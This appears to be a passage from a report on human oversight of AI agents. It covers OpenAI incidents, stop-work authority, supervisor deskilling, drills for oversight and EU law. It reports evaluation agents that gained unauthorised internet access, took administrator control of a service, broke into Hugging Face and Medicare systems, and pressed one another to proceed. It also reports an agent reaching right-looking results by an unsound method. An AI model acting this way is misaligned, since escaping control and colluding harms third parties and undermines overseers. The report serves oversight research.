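In the OpenAI case, a monitor raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced it to agents that were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service only after it failed on 4 July.

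In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the message exchange or understand its importance. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. The staff on call had less information than readers of the report have now, and security teams receive many false alarms. Even so, OpenAI noticed the June activity within a day. Most of the delay came from misunderstanding it, so a faster alarm alone would probably not have prevented the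 break-in.

OpenAI was also slow to notice what the agents did after the restart. They regained internet access on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff investigated an attack by using language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first had safeguards that blocked the attack records, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines, and now advise others to have one ready before an incident. A company that plans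 to use a language model to investigate its agent's logs should test the model on attack records in advance.

The Medicare breach went unnoticed for eight weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had logged the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. The company then took 29 days to email Services Australia, which runs Medicare. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and staff read it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

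OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him concluding that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. This enabled it to alert the New South Wales government to a later case within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. One case can't establish that the new monitoring is reliable, but 48 hours is much faster than 12 weeks.

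The table can include only discovered incidents, so typical delays may be longer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

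### What a person needs when an alarm calls them in

Research on automated cars has measured how well people take control at short notice. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) tested drivers in a simulator, where an obstacle appeared while they were busy with another task. The car warned them five or seven seconds ahead. Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally responded less well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control.

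An agent's supervisor will need much longer than these drivers, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a supervisor has to reconstruct the agent's situation from a log. Both studies also give reason to doubt that a quick response shows understanding. A supervisor might answer a 3 a.m. alarm within a minute and still choose the wrong command.

The supervisor's first task should therefore be one that a half-informed person can do safely, such as keeping the agent paused. The alert should identify the rule at risk, the relevant steps, the programs still running and what will happen if nobody responds. The supervisor can then check whether the system is in a safe state before diagnosing the fault. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the harness should keep the agent paused and call someone else. Hugging Face made a similar change after attackers spread through its systems over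 a weekend, and a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Who may stop the work and who may restart it

On oil platforms and construction sites, stop-work authority allows any worker who sees a serious danger to halt the job without first persuading a manager. Employers promise not to punish someone who stops work in good faith, even if the danger turns out not to be real. Under US rules for offshore oil and gas operations, the person with ultimate authority over the facility decides when work can resume.

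Han and Boyle propose a similar division for AI agents, arguing that stopping an agent needs less evidence than restarting it. Restrictions that an organisation has authorised in advance would take effect at once, with review afterwards. Restoring the agent's powers would require new evidence and independent approval. The proposal fits cases where a safe state exists. If there is no safe state, stopping also needs evidence, because it may cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

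Under such a rule, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June without proving that it was dangerous. Before the restart on 7 July, someone would have had to ask what the agents had been doing and whether anyone had seen it before, and then approve the restart. Asking might have brought the late-May observations to the right people.

For the database move, every supervisor, engineer and member of the finance team should be able to pause the agent. After a serious alarm, a supervisor should not restart it alone. An engineer who was not involved in the stop should first confirm that:

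- someone has explained the event, or removed the agent's ability to repeat it
- the data and the agent's notes agree about what it has completed
- the permissions and prohibitions are still correct.

Temporary permissions from before the stop, such as the one to skip the address test, should lapse unless someone grants them again.

The harness should let a paused agent resume only when an authorised person instructs it to. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent paused after reasoning that the task didn't authorise it to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline.

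### When an automatic pause is worth a false stop

A trajectory monitor can pause an agent faster than any person, but it will sometimes be wrong. An automatic pause is worthwhile on average if

p × q × H > C

A pause is worthwhile when pqH > C, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, q is the chance that the supervisor then recognises the problem, H is the cost of the harm, and C is the cost of the pause. Suppose a pause costs $200 in staff time and delay, and losing a live database table would cost $100,000. If the supervisor always recognises a real problem, the pause pays for itself when more than one alarm in 500 is real. For a skipped test that would cost $1,000 to fix later, more than one alarm in five would have to be real. The monitor should therefore pause the agent before a suspected deletion but only send a message about a skipped test.

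If supervisors get used to pressing "resume" and recognise only 10% of real problems, an alarm about a deletion has to be real at least one time in 50 to justify the pause. That rate of recognition is realistic, since the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Besides taking up time, false stops can therefore make the next real stop less effective.

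If each of the 20 false alarms expected during the database move paused the agent for 15 minutes, the delay would total five hours, or about 8% of the run. A single pause that nobody answers overnight could last longer. The company can reduce the delay by having the harness hold only the suspicious command. The agent could then wait for a decision about the 12 tables while its programs continue to copy records, as long as the old database has enough free space to last until someone answers.

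## Training supervisors, testing oversight and assigning responsibility

Supervisors who press "resume" on nine out of ten real problems may be tired or numbed by false alarms, but they may also have lost the skill to recognise a problem. Breaks and better alarms can help with the first two, but restoring a skill takes practice. A company can't tell how much practice its supervisors need until it tests them.

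### How skill fades

An engineer learns to judge whether a database table is safe to delete by examining many tables and misjudging a few. Once an agent examines the tables, the engineer no longer gets that practice or learns from those mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that heavy use of automation weakens judgement as well as technique, because people have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other explanations or doubt a result. Bainbridge described the same loss of practice in plant operators.

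An engineer who has moved databases by hand may get out of practice, but one who has only ever supervised agents may never have learned what a bad conversion rule looks like. Mitchell and colleagues find the second case especially worrying. Companies that hire supervisors may therefore have a bigger problem in five years, when fewer applicants have done the work themselves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres used the software for only some examinations. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795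 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't establish that the software caused the fall. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. It covered only 19 doctors, all of them experienced, and didn't follow them long enough to show whether the loss lasts. If the effect is real, an agent's supervisor might lose more skill, because these doctors still carried out every examination themselves.

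A smaller study suggests that cognitive skills fade before manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised flying by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a supervisor of the database move may still remember how to write a query but have lost the habit of asking what a strange result means.

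### How reactor operators and pilots stay in practice

In the United States, a reactor operator's licence lasts six years and covers a particular plant. To keep it, the operator must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. They must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts as an operator each quarter. Anyone who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under a colleague's direction before resuming. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator, and captains take a proficiency check at least once a year.

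Simulators let crews practise handling failures that most of them will never face at work. They can also teach people when a familiar rule stops applying. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned to keep the cooling system from filling completely, but that rule no longer applied once the system had a leak.

The company with the customer records could copy the limit on how long skills can go unused. For example, a supervisor who hasn't worked on a run for three months could spend the first shift back alongside a colleague. A two-year training cycle would be too slow, though, because an agent's model may change within months, while a reactor changes little over decades. A supervisor who learned the job on GPT-5.6 Sol would need retraining for GPT-6 Astra, whose shorter traces reveal less. A qualification should therefore cover one model and one harness, and lapse when either changes substantially.

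A simulator for agents is relatively easy to build because the company can run the real model in the real harness on a practice database of invented customers, whereas a reactor simulator has to imitate a physical plant.

### A drill for the database move

The drill below lasts four hours and involves two supervisors, who know only that a fault may occur. Beforehand, an engineer alters the copying program so that after 40 minutes it starts to lose some of the address changes customers make while a batch is loading.

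| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first supervisor takes over a run already in progress. |
| 40 | The copying program begins to lose address changes. |
| 70 | The sample comparison finds 2 old addresses among 300 records, too few for an alarm. |
| 120 | The first supervisor hands over to the second. |
| 150 | A new sample finds 3 more. The agent reports that these customers have only just moved. |
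| 200 | The agent asks for permission to delete the change log, which lists every change customers have made since copying began. |

Neither sample is alarming by itself, and the agent's explanation is plausible. A supervisor who knows about both samples has more reason to suspect the copying program, so the drill tests whether the incoming supervisor learns about the first sample during the handoff. The request at minute 200 sets the deadline. Without the change log, engineers would have to compare all the records to find the wrong ones.

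The company can score four things:

- **Detection.** One of the supervisors identifies the loss of address changes before minute 200.
- **Delay.** The clock starts at minute 40, when the fault begins, and not when the first clue appears.
- **Correct action.** The supervisor stops loading, keeps the change log and calls an engineer. Asking the agent to correct the five addresses fails, because every other lost change remains.
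- **Handoff.** The first supervisor's note mentions the two old addresses, and the second supervisor follows them up.

Suppose the second supervisor identifies the fault at minute 165 and stops loading at minute 175. The pair took 125 minutes to notice and understand the fault and 10 to act, using 135 of the 160 minutes available. The company can use these measured times instead of guesses in its time budget for interventions.

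Half of the drills should contain no fault. If every drill contained a fault, a supervisor could get a perfect score by stopping every run. OpenAI's monitorability formula can combine the results from both kinds of drill into one score.

A live agent may behave differently in each drill, which makes supervisors' scores hard to compare. The company can instead play back a recorded run until a supervisor intervenes, then start the live agent from the saved state at that point. It should also run some drills with a live agent throughout, because an agent that recognises a practice database may behave better than usual, and a recording can't show this.

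Supervisors also need to do some of the work themselves between drills. Once a month, each could write a conversion rule from the old database's documentation, or restore a deleted table from a backup. The pilots' results suggest spending more of this time on diagnosis, for example by having supervisors find the cause of a failed batch without the agent. It is an open question whether such practice would maintain the skills of an agent's supervisor.

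### Testing the whole arrangement

Good parts can make up a weak arrangement. If the monitor flags 80% of faults, supervisors understand 70% of the flagged ones, and they act in time on 90% of those, the company stops

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 50%

of faults. A second safeguard, such as the sample comparison, raises this share, but by how much depends on whether it misses the same faults. The company can find out by planting faults in complete practice runs and counting how many cause simulated harm before anyone stops them. It should record the number of false stops and the amount of work completed as well, since an arrangement that never lets the agent finish would prevent every failure.

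If no planted fault gets through, the company still can't conclude that none ever will. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

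p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if 300 independent trials produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. That limit is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A company will rarely be able to run 300 full drills with a fault and 300 without, which would take 2,400 hours of supervisors' time. Replaying ten-minute extracts takes less time, but it leaves out long watches and handoffs. The company could use extracts to measure how well supervisors recognise faults, and a smaller number of full drills to measure how much worse they do over a shift.

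The trials must also be independent. Drills that reuse the same faults are not, so 300 drills built from ten faults give good evidence only about those ten. Even if the ten were a random sample of all the kinds of fault that could occur, and the supervisors caught every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of kinds they would miss is about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). In practice, the engineers choose faults they can think of, so the real uncertainty is larger. Having people outside the project devise some of the faults would help.

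Comparing two arrangements takes fewer trials than proving that one is nearly perfect. The company would need about 120 faulty runs with each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting that one stops 85% of faults and the other 70%. It could choose between two handoff notes or two monitors this way.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Companies often cite a history without incidents, but this can be weak evidence that their oversight works. If 2% of database moves develop a dangerous fault, a company with no oversight still has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36) of completing 50 moves without one.

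Strong oversight that stops 90% of dangerous faults has about a 90% chance of producing 50 moves without harm. Weak oversight that stops 10% has about a 40% chance. The clean record is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely under strong oversight. If the company starts out thinking the two equally likely, 50 harmless moves raise its confidence to 69% that its oversight is strong.

Testing with three planted faults would be more informative. Strong oversight would have a 0.9³ = 73% chance of stopping all three, and weak oversight a 0.1³ = 0.1% chance, a ratio of 729 to 1. The test's value depends on the planted faults resembling real ones, but even a much smaller ratio would be stronger evidence than the quiet record.

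The calculation also assumes that the company eventually notices every harmful fault. If half go unnoticed, 50 quiet moves are only about 1.5 times as likely under strong oversight as under weaker oversight. OpenAI took eight weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and until then that part of the company's record looked clean.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Research in a laboratory shows why a test should examine how an agent reached its result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society with a computational biology team. The team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks, then examines the agents' results and logs.

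In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's final values fell within the allowed range, so an automatic check would have passed them. When the scientists reviewed its work, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The values were in range because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

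Another task was to classify a fly's leg as planted or swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He also warned that an agent can shift every label by one video frame when it passes data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

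The leg plot is useful because someone who knew about flies chose it. An engineer who knows the company's business could choose similar signs for the database move. For instance, if customers need an account before they can order, an order dated before its account was created points to a damaged date. A supervisor can check the number of such orders at a glance without reading the agent's log.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires four things: adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The fourth depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. They argue that developers concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the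 agent has done. To illustrate the difficulty, they cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The fieldwork cases come from one laboratory, where experts reviewed completed benchmark runs without time pressure, so they provide little evidence about supervising a live agent at night. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of 17 developers and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement among these three works is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be.

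### Who answers for a failure

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "Most importantly, you’re always in control." Passi and Singh object that such assurances make users responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a powerless supervisor absorbs blame for failures that others shaped.

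The laboratory cases don't demonstrate this, since nobody in them took the blame for an agent's mistake. Anthropic's permission test, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands, supports the argument better. Relying on such approvals gives an organisation little protection, though it leaves a record that a named person approved the commands.

Spreading responsibility is also risky. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility becomes fragmented because the model's developer, the agent's supplier and the company using it each control part of the system. A company can avoid both problems by making one person responsible for each decision and giving that person what they need to make it.

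| Decision in the database move | Who answers for it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permissions | Head of engineering | Authority to delay the run until technical blocks are in place |
| Staffing and training | Operations manager | Drill results and a budget |
| Pausing, approving and refusing | Supervisor on duty | The vital signs, time to read, and an engineer on call |
| Restarting after a serious alarm | An engineer who took no part in the stop | The full log |
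| Whether the model and harness work as documented | Their suppliers | A contractual duty to report faults and provide records |

Suppose a supervisor approves the deletion of a live table at 2 a.m. An inquiry can apply the four conditions by asking whether the supervisor knew that the agent sometimes mistakes live tables for abandoned ones, could see which programs used this table, could refuse without halting the whole move, and had time to check. If all four conditions were met and the supervisor approved without reading the request, the mistake is largely theirs. If the screen showed only the table's name, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the approval process and left the permission in place.

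### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used as safety components of certain products, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 applies to providers, which put a system on the market, and Article 26 applies to deployers, which use it.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

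- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the list for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can stop or reverse its actions. A web server halfway through the switch to the new database cannot be stopped safely.

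The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. If the system may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A company that rents its model may not control the full reasoning trace, so the logging duty may cover only what the company's own harness records.

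Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 26 doesn't clearly oblige deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. But the article protects a deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to implement them. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether the assigned person would notice a fault. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight, and asks for a named reviewer with defined authority, a defined trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens.

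These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amendment to 8 July and its publication in the EU's Official Journal to 24 July.

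Even then, the database move will probably fall outside both articles, because moving customer records isn't one of the listed uses. Classifying a use can be hard, though. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Other law already applies whatever the classification. If the company's customers are in the EU, accidentally losing or disclosing their personal data is a breach under data protection law. The company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the authorities, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.

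### Recommendations and promises

Non-binding guidance from the international AI safety meeting held in Singapore in May 2026 covers agents of every risk level. It recommends that people be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent, and reverse its actions, through controls that the agent can't tamper with. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for undoing its effects as well as stopping it. The guidance also advises companies to match human decisions to the risk and reversibility of each action, and to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

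The last recommendation needs a number to be useful. By the rule of three, 30 faultless deletions are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%, which is far too high to let the agent make the next one without approval. The guidance also acknowledges a large gap. It covers agents that malfunction or are compromised or misused, but not agents that work as designed yet effectively pursue the wrong goals.

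Gardhouse and colleagues report that 24 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, while Meta has refused. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to meet legal duties that apply to the most capable models. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they search and find no qualified evaluator. The code offers little help to an agent's supervisor. It lists safeguards such as incident monitoring tools but lets developers decide which are suitable, and it doesn't discuss emergency stops.

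A group of major Chinese developers has committed to show users the full chain of an agent's actions and to flag critical operations as they happen. OpenAI has also promised to limit any further loss of monitorability, but it hasn't specified the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept to it.

A customer can make some promises binding by writing them into a contract. Passi and Singh advise companies to require access to the logs relevant to an incident, a right to independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the supplier keeps records and when it must disclose a failure. They would count a result reached by an unsound method as an incident, even if no data leaked. The company moving its database could also require the supplier to warn it by a set deadline about misconduct by the same model elsewhere, and to give notice before replacing the model. A small customer may lack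 the bargaining power to get such terms from a large developer, but it can still keep its own copy of everything that passes through the harness, on a machine the agent can't reach.
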